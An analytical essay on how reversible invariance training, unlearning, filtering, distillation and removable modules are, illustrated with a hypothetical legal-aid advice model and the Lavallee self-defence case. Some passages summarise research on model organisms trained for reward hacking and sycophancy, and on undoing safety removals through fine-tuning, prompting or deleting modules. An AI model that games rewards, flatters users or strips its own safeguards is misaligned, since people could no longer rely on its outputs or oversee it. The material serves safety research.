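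If the formula is right, unlearning that acts on low-variance directions should be harder to undo. Xiao and colleagues tested this on questions about cybersecurity, which the original model answered with 57.6 per cent accuracy. One standard method lowered accuracy to 27.3 per cent, and retraining on other questions from the set raised it again to 55.8 per cent. When they changed the method to act on low-variance directions, accuracy after retraining was still 52.0 per cent. It was 37.2 per cent with an older technique that removes high-variance directions from the training updates, and 31.6 per cent with both. Variance matters, but their own change had little effect without the older technique.

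The formula gives the number of training steps, but the office is more likely to run short of labelled files. Rescaling the activations before fitting a new layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, can put a low-variance feature on the same scale as a high-variance one, so it may need few extra steps. The number of files needed depends more on how clearly the feature stands out from other variation along the same direction.

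### Why a relevance judgment is harder to restore than a fact

A memorised secret has one correct completion, so anyone who knows it can check whether it has returned. The effect of earlier violence on a self-defence claim is harder to specify, because under *Lavallee* its weight depends on the threat. To learn how that weight varies, the advice model needs files with and without earlier violence, at several levels of present threat. A few files in which a battered defendant succeeded could teach it to add a fixed amount to every claim that involves earlier violence.

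The office could likewise test the model on cases left out of the retraining, by correcting the labels only on files about physical assaults and then checking files about threats. If the advice on threats also changed, the invariance training might have suppressed both features through a common mechanism. But verdicts, unlike birthdays, are not independent of each other, so a model that had never used either feature might also generalise from assaults to threats. The office would therefore still need to retrain the original pretrained model for comparison.

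Relearning experiments also supply the correct answers, which are scarce when lawyers still disagree about whether the feature is relevant. If the lawyers label 30 per cent of the files wrongly at random, the apparent difference between files with and without earlier violence shrinks to 40 per cent of its true size, and the office needs about six times as many files to measure it as precisely. If the errors follow a pattern, for example because some lawyers still look for an imminent attack, additional files only reinforce the old rule. Needing little retraining to recover the feature does not protect a model from bad labels, since a model that quickly learns to use the beatings correctly could learn just as quickly to treat them as an automatic defence.

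## Whether a feature that is still represented is enough to reconsider its relevance

The cost of retraining matters only once someone has decided that earlier violence should count. In *Lavallee* a court decided it, but the legal-aid office might want to discover the mistake sooner, from its own files. A feature that survives inside the model helps with this only if four conditions hold:

- *The model distinguishes the cases.* Its activations differ between a file with a history of beatings and the same file without one.
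- *It still works out what follows.* Some later calculation connects the beatings to how the defendant would have read a threat.
- *A signal reaches the people in charge.* The lawyers see something, such as a changed probability, that leads them to ask whether the beatings should matter.
- *The designers can restore the weight.* They can make the feature affect the advice again at a reasonable cost.

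Designers can't assume that a model represents the relevant distinction at all. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that what almost any picture depicts can be changed without changing an image network's hidden activations, even though nobody trained the network to ignore those changes. The aligned Llama model that seemed to read "black" as a colour may also have failed to represent the distinction it needed.

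Output-level training can leave the beatings represented in the model and still remove the signal that they might be relevant, which in *Lavallee* was the jury's acquittal. If the training works perfectly, the model gives the same probability to a file with the beatings and the same file without them, so a lawyer who compares the two learns nothing about whether the beatings matter. A probe might still read the beatings from layer 20 without an error, but the lawyer would learn only that the file mentions them, which anyone can see by reading it.

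### A thousand self-defence files

Suppose the office takes 1,000 files that mention earlier violence, writes a version of each without the mention, and checks whether the model's predicted verdict changes. The verdict *should* change in 50 of them, though the office doesn't know this yet. Before invariance training, the model changes its verdict in 40 of those 50 files and, wrongly, in 30 others. It therefore makes 40 errors, 10 missed changes and 30 unwarranted ones. Its invariance score, the share of pairs that get the same verdict, is 93 per cent.

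| Model | Right changes | Wrong changes | Missed changes | Errors | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invariance training | 40 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 93% |
| Training that halves all changes | 20 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 96.5% |
| Fully invariant | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% |

As the invariance score rises from 93 to 100 per cent, the number of errors rises from 40 to 50. A perfect model would have an invariance score of 95 per cent, so an office that chose the model with the highest score would choose the worst model in the table over a perfect one.

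The office's own figures would hide the problem. If its lawyers label the pairs under the old rule, under which earlier violence never matters, all 70 changes count as errors and the fully invariant model makes no errors. Those 70 include the 40 changes that could have alerted the lawyers, so the office would try to train them away.

### When invariance is the better policy

Let r be the number of files in which the feature should matter, h the number of right changes and f the number of wrong ones. Then:

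errors without invariance training = (r − h) + f

errors with full invariance = r

Invariance training therefore reduces errors whenever f is larger than h, that is, whenever fewer than half of the model's changes are right. In the example, 40 of 70 are right, so the training leads to slightly more errors. If the model made 20 right changes and 60 wrong ones, it would make 90 errors without the training and 50 with it.

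Invariance is also more likely to be the better choice when the feature rarely matters. The model in the example catches 80 per cent of the files in which the feature matters and wrongly changes its verdict in about 3 per cent of the rest. At the same rates, if the feature mattered in only 30 of 1,000 files, the model would make about 24 right changes and 31 wrong ones. The two would be equal if the feature mattered in about 38 files. The choice also depends on how serious each kind of error is. With the original numbers, invariance is better if a wrong change does more than a third more harm than a missed one. A missed change might lead a woman with a good defence to plead guilty, while a wrong one might send a hopeless claim to trial, so the office would have to weigh these harms before choosing.

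Models often respond to identity when they shouldn't, as when the toxicity classifier reacts to "Some people are gay." Pres and colleagues want invariance to a user's background only when it is irrelevant to the task, and they warn that too much consistency could make a model harmfully rigid. That limit is sensible, but someone still has to decide for which tasks a user's background is irrelevant.

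### Pairs that deserve different answers

Garg and colleagues faced that decision with asymmetric pairs such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". They dealt with such pairs by applying logit pairing only to comments that human raters had marked as non-toxic. They expected most asymmetric pairs to start from a toxic comment, because an insult that depends on naming one group usually stops being an insult when the name changes.

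Restricting the penalty to non-toxic comments failed as a remedy. The average difference in predicted probability between a toxic comment and its altered versions was 0.241 without any intervention, and it still fell to 0.029 under the restricted penalty, compared with 0.010 when the penalty applied to all comments with λ = 1. The restricted training had made the embeddings of identity words similar, and the network used the same embeddings for every comment. Some asymmetric pairs also start from a harmless comment, as when "black power" becomes "white power".

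Garg and colleagues then looked at the mistakes of the classifier trained with λ = 5. Among toxic comments containing identity words, it missed 83 that the original classifier had caught and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterpart, compared with none of the 20. But the new classifier was better at recognising harmless comments, and a forum might reasonably prefer that trade-off.

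*Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) tries to find asymmetric pairs automatically. It applies the penalty only when it estimates that the altered sentence is at least as likely as the original. A stereotype tends to be less likely once another group replaces its usual target, so the method leaves that pair out. This wouldn't help much with case files, because how often people write about beatings has little bearing on whether a court should consider them.

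### Recognising a difference and deciding what follows

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models treat groups differently when they should. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, and in half of each set the right answer depends on the group. A typical question in the set on American discrimination law asks which item a shop that bans headwear might refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

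Their two measures can be calculated for the 1,000-file example. *Difference awareness* is the share of relevant differences that the model gets right, here 40 out of 50, or 0.80. *Contextual awareness* is the number of right distinctions divided by that number plus the number of distinctions the model makes where groups deserve equal treatment, here 40 out of 70, or 0.57. Invariance is the better policy when contextual awareness is below one half. However, a benchmark in which half the questions call for a distinction makes a model look safer than it would be where few cases call for one. With the same rates of right and wrong distinctions, the model in the example would have a contextual awareness of 0.96 on such a benchmark.

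GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on Wang and colleagues' new measures. Telling models to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every test. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. A prompt doesn't change any weights, so the model still had the information it had used before. Wang and colleagues found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks treated any difference between groups as a fault. Designers who relied on those benchmarks would have had no warning that a relevant difference had disappeared from the answers.

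Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, prompted ten models first to label whether group membership should matter in a situation, then to make a decision based on that label. Across four of the question sets, this gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and set. The result is less impressive than it looks, because difference awareness is scored only on questions where group membership should matter, and some models labelled it as relevant almost every time. Llama 3 8B did so for at least 98.9 per cent of the questions in each set, when the correct share was half.

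In a second, more informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' own labels with correct ones, and then with the opposite labels. Correct labels helped with questions on affirmative action and cultural appropriation. On two sets about harmful stereotypes, the decisions barely changed, and Qwen3-8B sometimes did as well or better with the wrong labels. Recognising that a difference matters was therefore not enough for a good decision. An advice model could likewise treat the beatings as relevant but draw the wrong conclusion, for example that they gave the defendant a motive for revenge.

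Retraining can improve the model's decisions, but it may bring prejudice back. *DART* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 4,800 examples from a stronger model, then compared the model's explanations from before and after fine-tuning and corrected the harmful ones. Accuracy on difference-awareness questions rose from 39.0 to 68.8 per cent. The correction was necessary because gains in accuracy could come with more harmful explanations. This harm is hard to measure because the available tools were not designed for answers that have to mention groups.

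### Correct cues lose as much influence as wrong ones

Irpan and colleagues measured sycophancy with users who suggested a wrong answer, but users are sometimes right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested both correct and incorrect suggestions. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two related methods on the same 1,213 questions. They then added a cue to questions that a model got wrong without one. The cue named either the correct answer or a different wrong one.

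Before training, the models followed correct cues on more than half of these questions, and did the same for wrong cues. After training, they followed both much less, and the drop was about the same for each. Across the four methods, the drop for correct cues minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −0.02 to 0.07.

The cue still affected the answer through the same internal route. Earlier work had found that a small set of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, carried such cues. When the researchers reset these heads to their values without the cue, this corrected between 60 and 91 per cent of the errors that cues still caused, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 per cent. So the models still distinguished prompts with a cue from prompts without one, but this did not help them separate good suggestions from bad ones.

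The test was hard because the cues gave no evidence and the models could not answer the questions on their own. A self-defence file gives the advice model more evidence, since it describes the threat as well as the beatings. The training data also encouraged the models to ignore correct cues. Only 239 of the training cues were correct, and for Gemma, BCT's target answer differed from the cue on 144 of those questions. Gupta and colleagues tried BCT targets that depended on whether the cue was correct, but this mostly weakened the training's effect without making it selective.

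### Training a model on its own answers

Methods like BCT push a model towards answers it already gives, so their effect depends on how good those answers are. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied this with 108 *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately fine-tune to misbehave in a controlled way. There were four kinds of misbehaviour:

- *Reward hacking*: exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for instance by writing code that only handles the known test cases.
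- *Emergent misalignment*: behaving badly in general after training on risky financial advice.
- *Spurious correlation*: relying on whether a restaurant review mentions the ambience when predicting how positive it is.
- *Sycophancy*: agreeing with users who give a wrong answer to a mathematical problem.

Each of the 602 runs applied one of seven consistency methods to a misbehaving model and measured how its rate of misbehaviour changed. Five methods had the model produce new training answers, for example by revising a draft or choosing the answer it gave the highest probability. The other two were BCT and ACT. The table gives their average effect in percentage points and the share of runs in which misbehaviour fell.

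| Misbehaviour | ACT, change | ACT, runs with a fall | BCT, change | BCT, runs with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | 100% | −48.5 | 95% |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | 95% | −17.5 | 95% |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | 30% | −13.2 | 70% |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | 10% | +10.0 | 35% |

Africa and Mani's explanation is that consistency training strengthens whatever stays the same when the prompt or the sampling changes. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, so training for agreement reinforced them. Reward hacking took many forms, so the same training weakened it. In support, they compared the training answers from a small and a large Llama model and found that the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model under different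 prompts. But in models with 70 billion weights, the answer-producing methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may hack more coherently.

Some of the reduction in reward hacking may also reflect general damage to the models. They averaged only 28 per cent on MMLU after ACT and 26 per cent after BCT, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

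Irpan and colleagues had found that the same two methods *reduced* sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before training. Ordinary chat models usually answer well when the prompt contains no cue, but their organisms were often sycophantic even then, and training copied that behaviour. This is plausible, though their sample prompt without a cue contains no user answer to agree with. A comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B suggests that the starting point matters. The five answer-producing methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version and left it almost unchanged in the chat version.

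If the advice model already applied the imminence rule to every file, BCT would make it apply the rule more uniformly. Irpan and colleagues count it as an advantage that BCT takes fresh answers from the current model, so a change in guidelines doesn't leave outdated answers in the training data. This would not help after *Lavallee*, because BCT would take its target answer from the file without the beatings, which can't show what difference the beatings should make.

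Africa and Mani trained the sycophantic models on only about 20 examples in which the user's answer was correct and the model confirmed it. In the runs they kept, the models then agreed with wrong answers 77.6 per cent of the time on average.

### What could alert the designers

The office's staff could use a probe to search a large archive for files that mention beatings, then compare the model's predictions with the actual verdicts. If claims in those files succeeded more often than the model predicted, the lawyers would have a reason to reconsider whether beatings are relevant. But the comparison would show only that courts treated these cases differently, not that they were right to do so. A jury's prejudice could produce a similar gap.

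The model's stated reasons are another possible source, but they may leave out what changed the answer, as Imran and colleagues found after BCT. One check is to change the facts described as decisive in those reasons and see whether the answer changes accordingly. A fully invariant advice model could pass this check. It might accurately report that it considered only the immediate danger, but this would not show the lawyers that the rule was wrong.

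A more useful source would be a copy of the model from before invariance training. The office could run both versions and send the lawyers every file on which the two gave different answers. In the example that would be 70 files, of which 40 contain a good reason to reconsider the rule. With a more prejudiced model, 20 of 80 files might be useful. The lawyers would still have to judge each file, and in 1985 they might have applied the imminence rule and dismissed every file.

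## Which methods make the designers' choice hard to reverse, and for whom

After *Lavallee*, everyone who relied on the advice model would have wanted it to take account of the beatings, but not all of them could have changed it. What people can reverse depends on their access to the model as well as on what it still represents. Four kinds of access matter:

- *The developer who kept the original weights* can go back to the model from before the invariance training, and controls any code that edits its activations.
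- *A holder of released weights* can run, edit and retrain a copy, but only of the version that the developer published.
- *A user who sees only outputs* can change the prompt and nothing else.
- *The model itself*, when someone asks it, may describe the feature or argue that it matters, but it cannot change its own weights by answering.

The methods below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to undo for someone who has the weights. The order can be different for a user.

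### Edits and modules that someone can switch off

The developer can turn off an eraser that works while the model runs, such as LEACE. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes another edit of this kind, which checks whether the activations look biased and, if so, shifts them in a direction that reduces the bias, without retraining. If the office published its weights and supplied such an edit as separate code, anyone who downloaded the weights could leave the code out, but a user of the office's website could not, because the edit would run on the office's computers.

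A removable module stores the correction separately from the model. Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, wanted a model that could run with or without gender information, because gender should not affect a question about nurses but may be needed for one about pregnancy. Their debiased model has the weights θ + δ, where θ is the ordinary model's weights and δ is a list of changes that are nearly all zero. Training alternates between adjusting θ for the main task and, with θ frozen, adjusting δ to keep the task accurate while making a probe for the feature fail. Adding δ hides the feature, and subtracting it restores the ordinary model.

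They limited δ to 1 per cent of BERT's weights. On biographies, a neural probe predicted gender with 67.2 per cent accuracy from an ordinary fine-tuned model and 53.7 per cent with the module on, where guessing would score 50. Accuracy in predicting professions was about 84 per cent in both cases. They also trained separate gender and age modules for a model that reads tweets. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50 for gender and 20 for age.

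| Model | Gender probe | Age probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.4 | 53.6 |
| Gender module on | 53.0 | 32.2 |
| Age module on | 53.8 | 30.1 |
| Both modules on | 52.8 | 30.2 |

Each module hid the other attribute almost as well as its own, probably because gender and age are correlated in these tweets. Switching off only the gender module would therefore restore very little information about gender. The office could face the same problem if it had separate modules for earlier violence and the couple's history of drinking. The modules were easier to separate when the researchers trained them after the main model instead of alongside it. With the age module on, the gender probe then scored 63.7 per cent.

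Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, replaced the switch with a dial, ω, that runs from 0 to 1. After each layer, their module multiplies every activation by a gate:

gate = 1 − log₂(ω + 1) / (1 + eˣ)

A small trained network computes x from the layer's activations. At ω = 0 the gate is always 1, so the module does nothing. If x is 0, the gate falls to about 0.71 at ω = 0.5 and to 0.5 at ω = 1. Training uses only ω = 0 and ω = 1, but the probes' accuracy still fell steadily as the researchers increased ω.

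In a search engine, turning the dial from 0 to 1 raised a measure of gender neutrality from 0.903 to 0.970 but lowered the ranking score from 0.234 to 0.168. The ranking score is an average across queries, where a query counts as 1 if its first relevant result is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. A model retrained in full to be about equally neutral had a ranking score of only 0.079. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) extends the idea to several attributes at once, with a gate that sets how strongly to erase each one.

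These modules remove a feature, so deleting one brings the feature back. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put the ability itself in the module instead. They added small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp to each layer of a language model. During pretraining, text from one of these fields always updated its own module but updated the shared weights only about half the time, so most of what the model learned about the field ended up in the module. The developer can switch the module on for trusted users and delete it from any copy given to outsiders.

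Roland and colleagues scored ability as the share of ordinary training compute that would have given the same performance. In a smaller test on children's stories, the model scored 0.99 on a topic whose module was on and 0.61 on a topic whose module was off, compared with 0.65 for a separate model that had never seen the switched-off topic. The method also worked well when labels were missing. With half the training text in the four technical fields unlabelled, the model scored 0.60 on the fields it was meant to lack, while a model trained with only the labelled text filtered out scored 0.85. This matters for a feature like earlier violence, which nobody could label in every document. But the researchers warn that clean separation may be impossible when an unwanted ability overlaps with a wanted one, and they do not know whether the separation lasts through later training as a chat assistant.

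### Changed weights, with and without a saved original

Invariance training normally overwrites the weights, but a developer who saved the originals can reload them. Storage is cheap, and a model with 8 billion weights takes up only 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. However, reloading discards anything the model learned later, such as new rules of evidence, and restores the faults that the training corrected. In the example of a thousand files, the original model made 30 wrong changes as well as 40 right ones.

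A developer without the original weights must retrain the model, like anyone else who has only the modified weights. The amount of retraining needed depends on how much of the feature the invariance training left in place. A user can sometimes reverse the choice without any training. Bouchouchi and colleagues brought back most of a fine-tuned model's gender stereotypes by telling it to write as if in the 1950s. A lawyer could similarly tell the advice model to consider the history of the relationship, but would first have to suspect that the history mattered.

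The developer can also write an eraser into the weights, so outsiders have no separate code to leave out. LEACE replaces the activations x with Ax + b, where the matrix A and vector b are fixed. If the next step multiplies the activations by a weight matrix M, the developer can store MA in place of M and add Mb to the constant term.

In the earlier example with two activations, LEACE turned (x₁, x₂) into (0.5x₂, x₂). Suppose the next layer computed 2x₁ + x₂. After the edit it computes 2x₂, so the developer stores the weights (0, 2) instead of (2, 1). Someone who downloads the model cannot work out the old weights, because (4, 0) and (1, 1.5) would also have become (0, 2). However, the network still computes x₁, so they could train a new connection to it. To prevent that, the developer would also have to rewrite the layers that produce x₁ and every other route that carries the feature. This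 argument rests on algebra, and how much retraining such a model would need has to be measured.

### Leaving material out of the training data

Designers can also keep the relevant material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology that could help someone make weapons from the data they used to train language models with 6.9 billion weights. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the main training set. The models did as well on unrelated tests as a model trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million word pieces of the kind of text the filter had removed, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

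O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it reads dangerous text. Someone with the weights could undo circuit breaking by fine-tuning the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same fine-tuning had no such effect on the filtered models. Filtering was weaker against a user who pasted in a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models used the abstract well, though adding circuit breaking largely stopped them. No model withstood fine-tuning and a helpful abstract together.

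A later study, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removed individual word pieces instead of whole documents and also found that unlearning is easier to undo than filtering. Among models with 1.8 billion weights, one that had learned and then unlearned biomedical knowledge needed a thirteenth as much fine-tuning text to recover it as a filtered model did, and the gap grew with model size. *DETER* (2026) reports that actively suppressing a subject during pretraining, on top of filtering, more than doubled the resistance to later fine-tuning compared with either filtering alone or unlearning. However, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that missing information explains the resistance. They altered one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models without changing its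 outputs, and it then relearned about as fast as an unfiltered model.

Filtering works less well for a relevance judgment than for technical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Violence in relationships appears in news, novels and medical advice, and removing all of it would damage the model. The office could more easily filter out legal writing that treats past violence as relevant to self-defence. Its model would then still recognise a beating, but its training data might not include the argument that persuaded the Supreme Court. A lawyer could supply that argument in the prompt, and the office could add it to the training data, if someone had kept the documents.

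### How suppression can become real loss

*Distillation* trains a new model, the *student*, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the *teacher*. If the teacher's outputs do not depend on a feature, the student can reproduce them without learning it. A feature that the teacher only suppresses may therefore be absent from the student.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this on small language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. One model, with 100 million weights, learned English and Korean, and another, with 300 million, learned the four operations of arithmetic. For each, the researchers also trained an *oracle*, a model of the same size that never learned Korean (in the first case) or multiplication and division (in the second).

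They then trained two students to match each oracle's outputs. One started from the weights of the model that had learned everything, and the other from random weights. The training loss measures how far the student's probabilities q differ from the teacher's probabilities p:

loss = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum runs over the possible next word pieces, and the loss is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Both students' losses came very close to zero. The researchers then trained each student on the missing material for 500 steps, tried ten learning rates, and recorded the fastest recovery. The student that had started from the full model relearned quickly, while the one that had started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle. So because of their starting weights, two models that gave nearly the same answers differed greatly in how easily they recovered an ability.

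In practice a developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers that had unlearned the material. Unlearning had reduced the best arithmetic teacher's accuracy from 87 to 1 per cent on multiplication and division, and from 88 to 80 per cent on addition and subtraction. Students trained from random weights on such teachers' outputs relearned the material much more slowly than the teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. A teacher that had unlearned less cleanly produced a student less resistant to relearning.

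Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the teacher's weights and then repairing them by distillation:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + αβ × random numbers

A larger α erases more of the old weights, and the model then takes longer to repair, while β sets the size of the random numbers. At the strongest setting, the method gave about the same resistance as training from scratch on filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. The method also made Gemma 2 2B slower to relearn hazardous knowledge, but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88 per cent. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired that model with too little data.

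The two-weight example suggests how much harder recovery becomes. Output-level training left the encoder weight at 0.87 and the output weight at 0. A student might start with both weights at 0.01. The teacher's answers do not depend on the feature, so training on them does not make either weight grow. Suppose the designers later retrain both weights in each model with steps of size 0.01, aiming for the feature to change the logit by 1. The suppressed model gets 90 per cent of the way in about 340 steps, and the student in about 1,140. If the student's weights had started at 0.0001, it would need only about 920 more steps, because small weights at first grow by a constant percentage per step. Real students would recover more slowly, since they would also have to learn to recognise violence from words.

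Distilling the advice model into a student is more likely to remove the connection between beatings and the verdict than the ability to recognise violence. The office would almost certainly start the student from a pretrained language model, which already recognises violence. If it started from random weights instead, a few thousand probabilities would not be enough for the student to learn language, so it would also need to train on a great deal of ordinary text generated by the teacher. If the teacher can still summarise a beating, the student would learn to recognise one from that text. The student would probably not learn how beatings bear on a verdict, because the teacher's advice no longer shows any connection.

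A student can also learn a trait from a teacher's outputs even when the outputs don't appear to contain it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which a teacher that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that this can happen even when the two models differ in starting weights, training data and architecture, although *Trait-Direction Drift* found the effect much weaker between different models. If an advice model's answers to paired files still differed slightly, its student might learn some of the connection.

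### What each party can do

In the table, E marks entries based on experiments and R marks those based on reasoning. The experiments concern subjects such as gender, languages and scientific knowledge, so applying their results to a legal feature requires extrapolation.

| Method | Developer | Holder of released weights | User who sees only outputs | Model when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit while the model runs | Turns it off (R) | Leaves it out (R) | Cannot turn it off (R) | Answers from the edited activations (R) |
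| Module that removes a feature | Turns it off (E) | Deletes it, if it is separate (R) | Needs a dial from the developer (R) | Answers from the edited activations (R) |
| Module that contains an ability | Turns it on (E) | Must retrain if the developer deleted it (E) | Needs the developer's permission (R) | Largely lacks the ability (R) |
| Fine-tuned weights | Reloads the original (R) or, without one, retrains (E) | Retrains, often quickly (E) | Can sometimes reverse it with a prompt (E) | May still describe the feature (R) |
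| Erasure written into the weights | Reloads the original (R) | Retrains, at unknown cost (R) | Has little chance (R) | May overlook the feature (R) |
| Student trained from random weights | Goes back to the model before invariance training (R) | Retrains, slowly (E) | Can explain the feature in a prompt (R) | May not know what is missing (R) |
| Filtered training data | Trains again with the missing data (R) | Retrains, slowly in most tests (E) | Can supply missing facts (E) | May not know what is missing (R) |

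Every entry in the last column is an inference. A chatbot that can still describe the beatings might argue convincingly that they matter, but the argument would change later advice only if a person with more access acted on it. An AI agent that could run training jobs on its own weights would have the same access as any other holder of the weights.

### The case for making removal durable

If the office can easily reverse its choice, someone with bad intentions may be able to as well. Masoudian and colleagues warn that someone could misuse their method by turning down the dial in a system that recommends jobs. An employer who downloaded a hiring model with a removable race module could discriminate just by deleting the module, without the applicants knowing.

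Publishing the weights makes the designers' choice harder to reverse, because developers cannot recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues begin with a passage from the *International AI Safety Report* that makes this point about flawed and dangerous models, and it applies equally to mistaken relevance judgments. If the office had published its advice model in 1985, copies held by others could have kept applying the imminence rule after 1990, whatever the office did with its own.

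Durable removal makes the most sense when the designers are confident in their judgment and misuse would do great harm, as with weapons knowledge or race in hiring. It makes much less sense for earlier violence, because a stranger who made the advice model consider past beatings would do little damage, and the courts reversed the original judgment within a few years.

Developers can also avoid part of the conflict by making removal hard to reverse in the copies they publish but reversible in the copy they keep. Roland and colleagues' modules would allow this for a whole field of knowledge. To build such a module for a relevance judgment, the office would have needed files labelled under the alternative rule in 1985, so someone would have had to take that rule seriously before the court did.

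### When nobody wants to reverse the choice

Keeping the original weights is no help if people stop questioning the judgment. Philosophers such as William MacAskill discuss a much larger version of this problem as *value lock-in*, in which one set of values persists for a very long time. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief and models how it could arise when people and an AI system learn from each other. In its simulations, the outcome depends on this quantity:

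(N − 1) λ₁λ₂

N is the number of agents, and λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much the people and the AI trust each other. At 0.9, just below the threshold of 1, the group's belief moved towards the truth, but at 1.1 it settled on a false value in all 15 runs. With 101 agents, a trust of only 0.1 in each direction is enough to reach the threshold. Real lawyers do not update their beliefs by a formula, so the threshold is not a prediction, but the mechanism is plausible.

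The office could create such a loop if it let its lawyers see the model's advice while labelling new files, then trained the next model on those labels. Each model would learn the imminence rule from lawyers who had partly learned it from the previous model. To prevent this, the office could have some lawyers label files without seeing the advice and keep the verdicts of juries that had never heard it.
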